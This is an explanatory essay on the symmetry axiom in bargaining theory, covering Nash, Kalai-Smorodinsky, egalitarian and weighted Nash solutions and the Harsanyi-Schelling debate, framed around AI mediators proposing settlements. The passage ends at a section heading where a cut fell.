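# Symmetry in bargaining solutions, and when AI mediators should depart from it

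## What does the symmetry axiom say?

Bargaining theory studies how two or more parties share what they can gain by cooperating. It is part of game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Examples of bargaining problems include a union and an employer negotiating a wage, a couple dividing the housework, and two governments setting a tariff. In each case, they would all rather have some agreement than none, but they want different ones. A bargaining solution is a rule that selects one outcome for every such problem.

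Some economists treat these rules as predictions of where rational bargainers will end up. Others treat them as prescriptions, much like an arbitrator's decision, as Kıbrıs (2008) explains in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*. The prescriptive use is the one that matters to anyone who proposes a settlement to disputing parties. That includes an AI mediator, meaning an AI system that serves all the parties, gathers their information and proposes terms.

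Most of the best-known rules assume symmetry, which says that parties who look alike in the description of the problem must gain equally. This sounds almost self-evident, and *A Metric on Solutions of the Bargaining Problem* (Steinerberger, 2026) lists it among three axioms that are "mostly undisputed". But how much the axiom requires depends on what the description includes, and the description includes very little.

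### The bargaining problem

Suppose two business partners, Ana and Ben, can earn 100 together and nothing apart. Each cares only about money and values every extra unit equally, so we can use the amount of money each partner gets as their utility, the number that measures how good an outcome is for that person. Ana's utility is u₁ and Ben's is u₂. They can reach any pair of non-negative utilities with u₁ + u₂ ≤ 100. On a graph, these pairs fill a triangle. Its sloping edge, called the frontier, contains the outcomes in which the partners divide the full 100.

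S is the set of feasible pairs. The disagreement point d = (d₁, d₂) is what each party gets if they reach no agreement, here (0, 0). S and d together make up the bargaining problem. The surplus is what agreement makes available beyond d, here 100.

Theorists usually assume that S is closed, bounded and convex. Convexity means that if two outcomes are feasible, so is every point on the straight line between them. Theorists justify this by pointing out that parties can always agree to a lottery. For example, a couple who cannot choose between the park and the cinema can toss a coin. A lottery between two outcomes lies on the line between them because its utility is the average of the utilities of its prizes, weighted by their chances. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern introduced this kind of utility in the 1940s. It has no natural zero or unit, so if u represents a person's preferences,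 3u + 7 does too.

The pair (S, d) leaves out everything else about the negotiation, such as which partner had the idea, who worked longer hours, and whether "Ben" is one man or a firm with five hundred employees. Two negotiations with the same S and d count as the same problem and get the same solution, however different they are physically. Kıbrıs notes that this feature is called welfarism and that critics of the theory have attacked it. Under the broader principle of equal treatment of equals, parties alike in every *relevant* fact get equal shares. Symmetry is the version of this principle in which the only relevant facts are utilities and the disagreement point.

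### Nash's axioms and his theorem

The mathematician John Nash founded this branch of the theory. In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), he set out conditions that any reasonable solution should meet, instead of arguing for a particular division, and showed that only one solution meets them. The conditions below use f(S, d) for the outcome that a solution selects, with f₁ for Ana's part and f₂ for Ben's.

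- *Efficiency*: the parties do not settle on an outcome if another would be better for both. If v and w are in S, with w₁ > v₁ and w₂ > v₂, then f(S, d) ≠ v.
- *Symmetry*: if swapping the parties leaves the problem unchanged, they get equal utility. If d₁ = d₂, and S contains (b, a) whenever it contains (a, b), then f₁(S, d) = f₂(S, d).
- *Scale invariance*: changing the zero or the unit of a party's utility does not change the agreement. If S′ and d′ come from S and d by replacing each uᵢ with αᵢuᵢ + βᵢ, where αᵢ > 0, then fᵢ(S′, d′) = αᵢfᵢ(S, d) + βᵢ.
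- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: removing outcomes that the parties would not have chosen anyway does not change the choice. If S′ is a part of S that still contains f(S, d), then f(S′, d) = f(S, d).

The formulas follow Osborne's (2018) *ECO2030* lecture slides from the University of Toronto. Nash listed only three assumptions about the bargain, because he took scale invariance directly from utility theory.

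Two of the axioms are enough to determine the outcome for Ana and Ben. Efficiency requires u₁ + u₂ = 100 and symmetry requires u₁ = u₂, so the outcome is (50, 50). Nash closes his paper with the same case, where money can serve as the measure of utility for both bargainers and each makes the same money profit.

The other two axioms matter once the problem is asymmetric. Suppose a regulation now caps Ben's pay at 60, while Ana can still get 100. The symmetry axiom no longer applies, but the split (50, 50) is still available, so independence requires the partners to keep it. This requirement is disputed. Thomson (2022), in *On the Axiomatic Theory of Bargaining*, prefers the neutral name "contraction independence", because calling the lost options irrelevant prejudges whether they were. He adds that Nash had misgivings about the axiom by 1953. R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa objected in 1957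 that removing options can hurt one party more than the other, and that the choice should arguably change when it does.

Nash's theorem is that exactly one solution satisfies all four axioms. It selects the outcome in S, with neither party below the disagreement point, that maximises the product of the gains:

(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂)

The proof is short, and it shows where symmetry comes in.

1. Let z be the outcome with the largest product of gains. There is such an outcome because S is closed and bounded, and there is only one because S is convex.
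2. Choose new zeros and units for the two utilities so that d becomes (0, 0) and z becomes (1, 1). By scale invariance, a solution that selects (1, 1) in the new units selects z in the old ones.
3. In the new units, no feasible outcome has u₁ + u₂ greater than 2. Suppose some outcome x did. By convexity the parties could move a small fraction ε of the way from (1, 1) towards x, and the product there would be 1 + ε(x₁ + x₂ − 2) + ε²(x₁ − 1)(x₂ − 1). For small enough ε this is more than 1, which contradicts the choice of z.
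4. So the whole feasible set fits inside a large square that has one side on the line u₁ + u₂ = 2 and is its own mirror image across the line u₁ = u₂. Treat this square as a bargaining problem. Swapping the parties leaves it unchanged. Symmetry therefore requires equal utilities, and efficiency pushes the outcome out to (1, 1).
5. Now shrink the square back to the actual feasible set. The point (1, 1) is still there, so by independence it remains the solution.

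The proof uses symmetry only in step 4, to find the solution to an invented bargaining problem on a square. Scale invariance and independence then extend that solution to the real problem. The rest of the argument would still hold if step 4 could put the solution elsewhere on the edge of the enclosing set, which is why dropping symmetry leaves a family of weighted Nash solutions.

Here is a lopsided case. Ana and Ben now divide one unit of some good. Ana's utility from a share s is √s, which makes her averse to risk: she prefers half for certain to a coin toss for the whole. Ben is indifferent between those two, and his utility from the remainder is 2(1 − s). If they disagree, both get zero. Since s = u₁², the frontier is

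u₂ = 2(1 − u₁²)

The product of the gains is 2u₁(1 − u₁²), which is largest at u₁ = 1/√3. The Nash solution is therefore (0.577, 1.333), and Ana gets one third of the good. Following the proof, we rescale the utilities to v₁ = √3·u₁ and v₂ = ¾u₂, which puts the solution at (1, 1). On the rescaled frontier, v₁ + v₂ equals 2 − (1 − v₁)²/2. This sum never exceeds 2 and equals 2 only at (1, 1), as step 3 requires.

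Kıbrıs uses the same preferences, apart from the unit of Ben's utility, in an example where a country negotiating to join the European Union bargains with it over the tariff the country may keep. When both sides are risk-neutral, the Nash solution sets the tariff at half of the range. When the candidate country is risk-averse in the same way as Ana, the tariff falls to one third of the range.

### Three other solutions that keep symmetry

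Efficiency, symmetry and scale invariance do not settle on one solution by themselves. The best-known alternative to Nash's replaces the fourth axiom. Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, gave four axioms that again single out one solution, a different one. It is the efficient outcome at which each party gets the same fraction of its largest possible gain. Let aᵢ be the most that party i could get without pushing the other below the disagreement point. Then the solution satisfies

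(u₁ − d₁)/(a₁ − d₁) = (u₂ − d₂)/(a₂ − d₂)

In the example, Ana's largest possible gain is 1 and Ben's is 2, so the line is u₂ = 2u₁. It meets the frontier at (0.618, 1.236), where each gets about 62 per cent of their own largest possible gain.

Kalai and Smorodinsky replace independence with individual monotonicity, which requires that if new outcomes become available and the other party's largest possible gain stays the same, you should not end up worse off. The Nash solution violates this requirement. The feasible set with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (⅔, ⅔) and (0, 1) is symmetric, and the Nash solution gives Ana and Ben ⅔ each. If the set is enlarged to reach a new corner at (½, 1), the most that either could get is still 1, but the Nash solution moves to (½, 1) and Ana loses a quarter of what she had. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution stays at (⅔, ⅔). Steinerberger shows that when each party's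 largest gain is set to 1, the two solutions are never further apart than in this enlarged problem, where the distance between them is √5/6, or about 0.37.

Equal fractions also have a drawback, as the cap on Ben's pay shows. With Ben limited to 60 and Ana to 100, giving each the same fraction of their maximum means 62.5 for Ana and 37.5 for Ben. Ben loses 12.5 because the regulation removed options the partners were not going to use.

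The egalitarian solution, which comes from Kalai (1977), in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*, is the best outcome at which the gains themselves are equal:

u₁ − d₁ = u₂ − d₂

On the example's frontier, the egalitarian solution is (0.781, 0.781). It satisfies symmetry, independence and Nash's form of efficiency. It is also strongly monotonic, meaning that no party loses when the feasible set grows. But it is not scale invariant. If we record Ben's utility in units twice as large, his numbers halve and his preferences stay the same, but Ana's share of the good falls from 61 to 38 per cent. The solution makes sense only to someone who accepts that a unit of utility for Ana is worth as much as a unit for Ben.

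*Maximin Relative Improvement* (Han, Banerjee and Sun, 2026) treats groups of people as bargainers who must share a single predictive model. In one case, the model predicts incomes in North Dakota from age. Compared with a baseline that just predicts the average, the possible improvement is about ten times larger for non-white workers than for white workers. Equal absolute improvements would take the white group almost to its optimum and leave the non-white group with very little of its possible improvement. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives both groups 57 per cent of their possible improvement. Another common criterion minimises the larger of the two groups' shortfalls from their own best models. It gives non-white workers 82 per cent of their possible improvement but leaves white workers worse off than under the baseline. All three criteria are symmetric between the groups, but their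 results differ this much because they equalise different things.

The relative utilitarian solution equalises nothing. It sets each party's largest possible gain to one and maximises the sum:

(u₁ − d₁)/(a₁ − d₁) + (u₂ − d₂)/(a₂ − d₂)

In the example this means maximising u₁ + u₂/2, which gives (0.5, 1.5), so Ana gets a quarter of the good. In *Rational Bargaining*, Peitler (2024) derives this solution from axioms that include scale invariance and a weakened form of independence. Under the weakened form, removing outcomes does not change the choice as long as everyone's largest possible gain stays the same. The cap on Ben's pay changes his largest possible gain, and here the change helps him, because the solution becomes 40 for Ana and 60 for Ben.

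Only a weaker form of symmetry holds in this case. When Ana and Ben divide 100 and value money equally, every efficient division has the same sum, so all of them tie, including the one that leaves Ben with nothing. Peitler therefore requires only that the *set* of selected outcomes be symmetric, so if (100, 0) is in it, (0, 100) must be too. He also weakens the axiom because some of his problems rule out lotteries. If the only possibilities are (0, 0), (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1), requiring strict equality would leave both parties with zero.

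| Solution | Outcome (u₁, u₂) on u₂ = 2(1 − u₁²) | Ana's share of the good | Which of Nash's axioms it gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | (0.577, 1.333) | 33% | none |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | (0.618, 1.236) | 38% | independence of irrelevant alternatives |
| Egalitarian | (0.781, 0.781) | 61% | scale invariance |
| Relative utilitarian | (0.5, 1.5) | 25% | independence, except in a weakened form |

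Four solutions that treat the parties symmetrically give Ana between a quarter and three fifths of the good. Their proofs all start from an invented symmetric problem. Nash encloses the real problem in a larger symmetric one, then uses independence to apply the answer to the real problem. For the Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions, Kıbrıs places a smaller symmetric problem inside the real one, then uses monotonicity to extend the answer to the real problem. Peitler also starts from an invented symmetric problem.

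### Where the axiom binds and where it does not

Osborne points out that symmetry directly restricts the solution only in symmetric problems. The division of the good is not symmetric, and changing units does not make it so. Halving Ben's numbers turns the frontier into u₂ = 1 − u₁², which still changes shape when Ana and Ben swap places. By itself, the axiom therefore permits every outcome in the table and every other point on the frontier.

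The symmetry axiom does not constrain even problems that are almost symmetric. If the earlier division of 100 also allowed an arrangement in which Ana gets 100 and Ben gets 1, the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions would hardly move from an even split. The relative utilitarian solution would select the new arrangement because its total, 101, is the highest. Steinerberger uses a problem like this to show how far the relative utilitarian solution can lie from the other two.

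A stricter axiom, anonymity, applies to every problem. It requires that if the parties trade places in the description, their payoffs trade places too. A rule that splits the surplus equally in symmetric problems and gives Ana all of it in every other problem satisfies symmetry but fails anonymity. Some writers call anonymity "symmetry". Steinerberger, for instance, uses the word for the condition that the labels "Player 1" and "Player 2" have no effect. Kıbrıs distinguishes the two axioms and notes that the literature commonly uses the weaker one. The choice between them doesn't affect the Nash solution, because symmetry and the other three axioms already yield a formula that treats the parties alike in every problem.

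Symmetry also does not require equal totals. Suppose that without an agreement Ana could earn 20 alone, while Ben would still earn zero. The disagreement point is now (20, 0) and the surplus is 80. The Nash solution maximises (u₁ − 20)u₂ on the line u₁ + u₂ = 100, which gives Ana 60 and Ben 40. It does this without giving Ana extra weight. Each partner gains 40 over the disagreement point, and the problem is symmetric if we measure utility from that point and leave out the outcomes that Ana would refuse. The Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions also give Ana 60 and Ben 40.

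Muthoo (2000) gives a similar example of a house sale in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*. The owner values the house at £50,000 and a buyer values it at £70,000, so a sale creates a surplus of £20,000, and equally patient bargainers would probably settle at £60,000. Muthoo then supposes that the housing market might pick up and end the talks, in which case the owner would make £3,000 elsewhere and the buyer £7,000. That leaves £10,000 of the surplus to divide. If they split it equally, the price is £58,000, and the owner's total profit is £8,000 and the buyer's is £12,000.

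So the choice of disagreement point matters a great deal, and not every alternative a party has belongs there. Osborne's slides distinguish a risk of breakdown from an outside option. Two inventors who bargain while a rival may beat them to market face a risk of breakdown, and their payoffs after a breakdown are the right disagreement point. A buyer who can go to another seller has an outside option, whose value should not be included. Ana's 20 counts if it is what she would be left with if the venture collapsed for reasons beyond the partners' control. If it is the salary from a job she could leave Ben to take, and a collapse would leave them both with nothing, the disagreement point stays at (0, 0). Each then gets 50, and since that is more than the job pays, Ana's threat to leave for it is not credible.

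## Does rational bargaining require symmetry?

Ben can ignore Ana's threat to leave because he knows that she is rational and would not carry it out. The usual defence of the symmetry axiom relies on the same kind of knowledge. According to this defence, if both partners reason well and know each other's preferences, neither can hope to get more than the other in a symmetric problem.

### Nash's two readings of the axiom

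In his 1950 paper, Nash assumes that the bargainers are highly rational, know each other's tastes fully and are "equal in bargaining skill". He says that the symmetry axiom expresses this equality. The axiom is therefore a factual assumption about the two bargainers, and it is false whenever one of them is the better negotiator.

In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), Nash rejected his earlier reading of the symmetry axiom as an assumption of equal bargaining ability. He argued that fully informed, rational people have no use for such an ability, because haggling works by misleading the other side about what you want, and you cannot mislead someone who already knows your utilities. He now took the axiom to mean that the mathematical description of the problem includes every difference between the parties that matters.

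Before Nash, economists had tended to agree for years that the outcome of bargaining depended on a vague "bargaining ability", according to *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989). Even von Neumann and Morgenstern left the outcome to the players' psychology. Nash broke with this by giving his bargainers no psychology apart from their preferences, which include their attitudes to risk.

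The second reading is also harder to defend. We can check whether two negotiators are equally skilled, but we need an argument to show that reason alone leads people in identical positions to equal shares.

### Harsanyi's argument from concessions

The economist John Harsanyi argued in 1956 that parties in a completely symmetric situation will share the gain equally, because neither would give the other better terms than the other would give him. His example was two firms that share a market and have the same costs, size, capital and even personalities. He said everybody will expect them to agree on equal profits. In *Bargaining in Ignorance of the Opponents' Utility Function* (1957), Harsanyi called symmetry the "fundamental postulate" of the theory. The intuition was that a rational bargainer does not expect a rational opponent to concede more than he would himself under similar conditions.

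Harsanyi took his model of concessions from a 1930 book by the Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen. Suppose Ana and Ben are dividing 100, and Ana demands 70 while Ben demands 60. If Ben gives way, Ana gets 70 instead of the 40 he is offering, a gain of 30. If neither gives way, she loses the 40. Her ratio of gain to loss is 30/40, or 0.75. Ben also stands to gain 30, but he would lose only the 30 that Ana is offering, so his ratio is 1. Ana has more to lose relative to what she could gain, so she makes the next concession.

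The rule favours the proposal with the larger product of gains. Ben's proposal has a product of 40 × 60 = 2,400, and Ana's has 70 × 30 = 2,100. A series of small concessions therefore takes the partners to the Nash solution, 50 each. The argument assumes symmetry by having both parties follow the same rule. In Harsanyi's formal version of this postulate, the formulas for the two parties' best strategies have the same form, with the variables swapped.

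### Schelling's attack

Thomas Schelling, an economist who studied conflict and deterrence, set out his objection in *For the Abandonment of Symmetry in the Theory of Cooperative Games* (1958), and the argument also appears as an appendix to his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He accepted that rational players can divide equally, but argued that they can also divide unequally. His argument runs as follows, with Ana and Ben as the players.

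1. Ana and Ben can have $100 as soon as they agree on how to divide it. Utility is proportional to dollars for both of them, and they know this.
2. They readily agree that Ana will get $80 and Ben $20.
3. We ask Ben why he accepted. He says he expected Ana to demand $80, knew that she expected to get it, and knew that she knew he would settle for $20. All of this was true.
4. Ana's expectations were equally correct, and they fitted Ben's.
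5. If Ben had insisted on $50, his demand would have clashed with Ana's, and both of them would have been wrong about what was going to happen.
6. So we cannot find a mistake in either person's reasoning unless we make equality part of the definition of rationality. That would assume what Harsanyi needed to prove.

How they came to share the expectation doesn't matter. They may have seen "Ana $80, Ben $20" written on a blackboard, or read about another pair who divided the money that way. If each confidently expects the other to follow that division, neither can rationally ignore it.

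Two people dividing $100 can arrive at the same split because they look for an option that stands out, which theorists now call a focal point. They would have almost no chance of matching by luck, since there are 9,999 ways to divide the money to the nearest cent. When Schelling asked a small sample of people to name any positive number, with the aim of matching one another, about 40 per cent chose the same one. Mathematical symmetry can also make an option stand out, and it may be the only clue when the players have nothing but numbers to go on. Most negotiators also have precedents, earlier offers and round figures, and we can learn only by observation how often they choose the symmetric option over these.

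Schelling also objected to symmetry in the *procedure*. Suppose talks end at midnight and each party's latest offer then counts. Under a symmetric procedure, both parties have the same last moment to change their offers. Each therefore makes a final offer without seeing the other's, and they might as well have arrived at 11:59. He compared this to a race for a $100 prize in which all the runners are equally fast and know it. Nobody has a reason to run, because every race ends in a tie and only the rule for ties matters.

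The room could also have a turnstile that lets a bargainer leave but not come back. The offer of anyone who leaves still stands. If Ana demands $80 and leaves first, Ben can take $20 or get nothing. Tossing a coin to decide who starts nearer the turnstile would give them equal prospects, but the division would still be unequal. An analyst could call this game symmetric because the average payoffs are equal, but Schelling thought the analyst would learn very little from that about how people would play it.

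### What Harsanyi's side can reply

Neither the 80/20 split nor a 37/63 split would involve a mistake. If the only test is whether expectations match, every division of the money passes, and the theory predicts nothing. Harsanyi (1962) addressed this gap in *Rationality Postulates for Bargaining Solutions in Cooperative and in Non-Cooperative Games*. The standard theory gives a unique answer only for two-person games of pure conflict and a few other special cases. Harsanyi added a small number of postulates, including limits on what rational players can consistently expect of each other, and obtained a unique answer for every class of game then known.

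I think the strongest reply for his side concerns a theory used to advise both parties from the description of the problem alone. In a symmetric problem, Ana's position is the same as Ben's. If the theory implies that Ana should expect $80, it must imply the same for Ben, and they cannot both get $80. The sign on the blackboard can break the tie because it is outside the description, and adding it to the description would make the problem asymmetric.

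Requiring symmetry works when an equal division is available. It works badly in a game that Luce and Raiffa discussed in 1957. The two players cannot communicate, and both do well if they coordinate, but each prefers a different way of doing so. Luce and Raiffa reasoned that any argument for one outcome has a mirror image that supports the other, so it seemed inevitable that both players would lose. Schelling answered that sensible players would follow any clue, even one that arbitrarily favoured one of them. For example, two drivers who meet at a desert crossroads are both better off if one goes first, even for a bad reason, than if they crash.

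Nash had meanwhile tried to derive his solution without starting from an axiom about equal outcomes. In his 1953 paper, both parties name their demands at the same time. If the demands are compatible, each gets what they asked for, and otherwise both get nothing. When Ana and Ben divide 100 this way, any pair of demands that adds up to 100 is an equilibrium, meaning that neither can do better by changing only their own demand. An 80/20 split is therefore an equilibrium, as Schelling would expect.

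Nash then made the parties slightly unsure how much there was to divide. Suppose that they are at 80/20, and that asking for one unit more adds two percentage points to the risk of getting nothing. For Ben, the extra unit raises his expected payoff from 20 to 0.98 × 21 = 20.58, so he asks for it. For Ana, it would lower hers from 80 to 0.98 × 81 = 79.38. In general, let p be the probability that the total demanded is available, and let p′ be the rate at which p changes as the total rises. Ana chooses u₁ to maximise u₁p(u₁ + u₂), which requires

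u₁ = −p/p′

Ben's condition has the same right-hand side, so their demands are equal. Binmore and colleagues show that as the uncertainty shrinks towards zero, any equilibrium with a chance of agreement approaches the Nash solution, even when the problem is not symmetric. Schelling found this kind of argument suggestive but not logically compelling. Bargainers who know exactly how much there is to divide need not behave as if they were unsure.

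Binmore and colleagues also describe a model in which two people take turns making offers and lose something with each delay. If they are equally impatient and the delays are very short, they divide the money equally. The model excludes threats that a party would not want to carry out. Its designers deal with the turnstile in the same way. They agree with Schelling that people can rarely bind themselves to a position, and without a real turnstile, a "final offer" may be bluster. But if the parties can divide a dollar only into whole cents, and waiting a round costs each of them less than 1 per cent, every division is possible again. Binmore and colleagues doubt that this matters much in practice, because they think people usually measure money more finely than the cost of a short delay.

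Harsanyi's approach had more influence. Innocenti (2008), in *Linking Strategic Interaction and Bargaining Theory*, concludes that later theorists fully developed only Harsanyi's side of the debate. Schelling's view of bargaining as a struggle to commit first still largely lacked formal models in 1989, according to Binmore and colleagues. Dutta (2023) takes up Schelling's view as a third approach, alongside alternating-offers and reputation models.

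### Predicting, advising and arbitrating

How much Schelling's argument matters depends on what we want the axiom for. Nash's original paper leaves this open, because it describes the solution both as the satisfaction each person "should expect to get" and as a "fair bargain".

Symmetry in the utilities is only one piece of evidence for someone predicting a negotiation. The forecaster also needs to know which outcomes stand out to the particular people involved and whether either of them can make a binding commitment.

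Wrongly assuming symmetry is also a serious mistake for someone advising one side. Suppose Ana has gone through the turnstile, leaving Ben with a choice between $20 and nothing. An adviser who tells Ben to hold out for half, on the grounds that the problem is symmetric, costs him $20. Ana's adviser should have told her before the talks to stand near the turnstile, so that she could leave Ben with that choice.

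Unlike the bargainers, an arbitrator does not have to guess what the parties expect from each other, because her award settles the matter, but she does have to justify it. The sign on the blackboard explains why Ana and Ben agreed on 80/20, but it does not justify awarding Ana $80. If nothing relevant distinguishes the parties, favouring one of them is arbitrary. This defence of symmetry rests on impartiality, and it would hold even if rational bargainers often ended up with unequal shares.

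Nydegger and Owen (1974), in *Two-Person Bargaining*, call symmetry the "fairness" axiom. They say it is often hard to demonstrate in actual bargaining, where skill and power differ, but difficult to quarrel with when all else is equal. Binmore and colleagues say their predictive theory has only peripheral relevance to how a reasonable arbiter would settle a dispute. Schelling was less critical when it came to arbitration. He noted that a legalistic solution needs some rationale for a single outcome, and that "pure casuistry is helpful if the alternative is vacuum".

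Unlike an arbitrator's ruling, a mediator's proposal can be refused by the parties. If Ana is sure she can get $80, she may reject an even split, however impartial it is. But a mediator's proposal can also work like the sign on the blackboard, because both parties see it and each knows that the other has seen it. A mediator who proposes 80/20 may therefore get 80/20, which is a good reason to ask her to justify it.

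### Equal gains or equal sacrifices

An impartial arbitrator still has to decide what to equalise. In *A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining* (2021), the economist Barry Nalebuff describes facing this problem when his company negotiated with a firm 2,000 times its size, whose lower ingredient prices could save $5 million. The large firm argued for equal gains in utility. It asked for $4 million of the saving because money mattered much less to it, so it needed more dollars to gain as much. Nalebuff's side argued for equal sacrifices. It replied that if money mattered so little to the large firm, that firm could easily give up $4 million, which would be about as much of a sacrifice for it as giving up $1 million would be for the small company.

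When the frontier is a straight line, the Nash solution resolves this dispute. If we set each side's largest possible gain to one, equal gains and equal sacrifices both mean half each. On other frontiers they can differ. Suppose Ana and Ben are sharing a serving of broccoli. Ben wants all of it, but Ana wants only two thirds. Each values every bit equally until they've had enough.

When applied to gains, Nash's axioms give Ana and Ben half the serving each. If Ana had wanted the whole serving, the problem would have been symmetric and they would have split it equally. That division is still available, so independence of irrelevant alternatives keeps it. When applied to sacrifices, the same axioms give a different division. Together Ana and Ben want one and two thirds servings, so they must give up two thirds between them. Each gives up one third of a serving, which leaves Ana with one third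 and Ben with two thirds.

Nalebuff objects to how both calculations use independence. In the first, Ana gets credit for giving up broccoli she never wanted. The second relies on imaginary outcomes that are worse for Ana than having no agreement. He therefore restricts the axiom to outcomes that are no worse than disagreement and no better than either party's ideal. With this restriction, symmetry, efficiency, scale invariance and a continuity condition leave the stretch of frontier between the relative utilitarian and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions, rather than a single outcome. In the broccoli case, Ana can get anything from 67 down to 40 per cent of the serving.

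To narrow this down, he tries two further axioms, each of which treats the parties alike.

The first is a looser form of symmetry. If a symmetric problem has a straight stretch of frontier through the equal point, every outcome on that stretch counts as a solution. This leads to the relative utilitarian solution, which gives Ana the two thirds she wants because each bit of broccoli satisfies a larger fraction of her smaller appetite.

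The second axiom requires the parties to reciprocate cooperation. Ana can leave Ben a third of the serving without losing anything, which gives him a third of his ideal. Ben loses something whenever he gives up part of the serving, so his loss and Ana's gain must together match her contribution. If he gives up 2/15 of the serving, he loses 2/15 of his ideal and Ana gains 1/5 of hers, which add up to one third. The axiom then selects the midpoint of the remaining frontier, where each party gets 60 per cent of their ideal. This is the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, and it gives Ana 40 per cent of the serving.

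The Nash solution may not be final either. *On perspective invariance in bargaining* (2026) proposes a different version of independence, under which an extension of the Nash solution gives the same answer for gains and sacrifices. Experiments do not settle which perspective people prefer. Nalebuff reports that Nydegger and Owen's subjects came closer to equal sacrifices. But in one game from a 1979 study by Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf, eight of nine negotiations ended at or near equal gains.

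### Welfarism and the missing facts

In Nalebuff's negotiation, the large firm's size mattered only because it affected how much the firm valued a dollar. Under welfarism, a fact can affect the solution only through the utilities or the disagreement point. As *Sociological versus strategic factors in bargaining* (1981) points out, most economic models describe possible outcomes entirely in terms of preferences. This assumption lets the same rule cover a wage, a tariff or the housework, but it also makes the arbitrator's case for symmetry much weaker. Even if nothing in the description distinguishes Ana from Ben, it may have left out the reason Ana deserves more.

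Suppose Ana worked 60 hours on the venture and Ben worked 20. They still have 100 to divide and get nothing if they disagree, so every symmetric solution that selects a single efficient outcome gives them 50 each. An arbitrator who thinks hours should count can change this split in two ways.

She can add the hours to the description. Let h₁ and h₂ be the hours worked, and give each party this fraction of the surplus:

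hᵢ/(h₁ + h₂)

Ana gets 75 and Ben gets 25, but the rule treats them alike. If they had worked equal hours, they would get equal shares, and if they had swapped hours, they would swap shares. The rule therefore satisfies equal treatment of equals, though it isn't welfarist, because the shares depend on hours worked.

Or she can leave the description alone and attach weights to the parties by name, 3/4 for Ana and 1/4 for Ben. A weighted Nash solution then maximises u₁^(3/4) × u₂^(1/4), which also gives Ana 75 and Ben 25. This keeps welfarism but drops symmetry.

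The two rules give the same split this year. If Ben works 60 hours next year and Ana works 20, the first rule gives Ben 75. The second still gives Ana 75 unless somebody changes the weights, and it doesn't specify when to change them. Ben can also challenge the first rule more easily, because it has a stated basis he can check, unlike a bare weight of 1/4. He can dispute the number of hours, or argue that hours are a poor measure of what each partner contributed.

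Someone still has to decide which facts belong in the description. Hours worked plausibly do, and experiments on contributions and need test which facts people actually count. But if being called Ana were a relevant fact, no two parties would ever be alike, and equal treatment of equals would require nothing. An arbitrator who prefers weights faces the same question when she has to justify them. She can state any reason for giving Ana more weight as a fact about the parties and apply the same formula to anyone else it is true of, but if she has no such reason, she is simply favoring Ana.

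## What solutions remain when symmetry is dropped?

An arbitrator who wants to give Ana more weight than Ben has to decide how the weights enter the calculation. Nash's other axioms allow only one formula, so if she accepts them, she only has to choose a single number in it. The Kalai-Smorodinsky, egalitarian and relative utilitarian solutions also have weighted versions, some of which need new axioms in place of symmetry. The same pair of weights can lead to very different settlements depending on the solution.

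### The weighted Nash solutions

*A Generalized Nash Solution for Two-Person Bargaining Games with Incomplete Information* (Harsanyi and Selten, 1972) extended Nash's theory to bargainers who lack some information about each other, and its solution uses a product of gains with unequal exponents. *Nonsymmetric Nash solutions and replications of 2-person bargaining* (Kalai, 1977) then characterised every solution that satisfies all of Nash's axioms except symmetry.

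The theorem needs one extra condition, which is that each party always ends up with more than its disagreement payoff. If a solution meets this condition and satisfies efficiency, scale invariance and independence of irrelevant alternatives, there is a number a between 0 and 1 such that the solution always selects the outcome that maximises

(u₁ − d₁)^a × (u₂ − d₂)^(1−a)

Ana's weight is a and Ben's is 1 − a. Every a between 0 and 1 gives a solution that satisfies the axioms, and a = ½ gives Nash's solution. Without the extra condition, the axioms would also be satisfied by the two dictatorial rules, which give one party everything it can get without pushing the other below the disagreement point.

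The proof resembles Nash's, but it starts from a triangle whose solution we don't know in advance.

1. Set the disagreement point to (0, 0) and consider the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Efficiency puts its solution on the sloping edge. Both parties must gain, so the solution is not at either end. It is therefore (a, 1 − a) for some a between 0 and 1. Symmetry would have made a equal to ½, but now it can be any number in between.
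2. Take any other problem and let z be the outcome with the largest weighted product, using this a. Change the units of the two utilities so that z becomes (a, 1 − a).
3. In the new units, no feasible outcome has u₁ + u₂ greater than 1. Near (a, 1 − a), a small move raises the weighted product whenever it raises this sum, so convexity rules out a larger sum just as it did in Nash's proof.
4. So every feasible outcome at which neither party loses lies inside the triangle. The triangle's solution, (a, 1 − a), is still available, so by independence it is also the solution to this smaller problem. Adding back the outcomes at which someone loses changes nothing, because the solution never selects them. Scale invariance then turns (a, 1 − a) back into z.

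The arbitrator's choice on one triangle therefore determines her choice in every other problem. If she would give Ana two thirds of that triangle, she must use a = 2/3 everywhere.

The theorem doesn't need efficiency. Suppose the solution to the triangle were an inefficient point x with x₁ + x₂ = 0.8. If we shrink the triangle by a tenth, scale invariance moves the solution to 0.9x. But x still fits inside the smaller triangle, so independence keeps the solution at x. Both can hold only if x is (0, 0), which the requirement that everyone gain rules out. *A characterization of the asymmetric Nash solution* (2015) replaces that requirement with a weaker one.

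Nash's formula extends to any number of parties. Vazirani (2009), in *2-Player Nash and Nonsymmetric Bargaining Games*, gives each party a whole number called its "clout" and raises its gain to that power before multiplying the gains together. If Ana's clout is 2 and Ben's is 1, the product is u₁²u₂, where u₁ is Ana's gain and u₂ is Ben's. This is largest at the same outcome as u₁^(2/3) × u₂^(1/3). Kalai proved that the symmetric Nash solution would select the same outcome for three bargainers, two of them copies of Ana.

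When the partners divide 100 and value money equally, Ana simply gets 100a. The example from earlier, in which they divide one unit of a good along the frontier u₂ = 2(1 − u₁²), is less obvious. Maximising the weighted product there gives Ana the share

s = a/(2 − a)

With equal weights she gets one third, as before. With weights of 2:1 (a = 2/3), she gets half, and the outcome is (0.707, 1.0).

### What the weight measures

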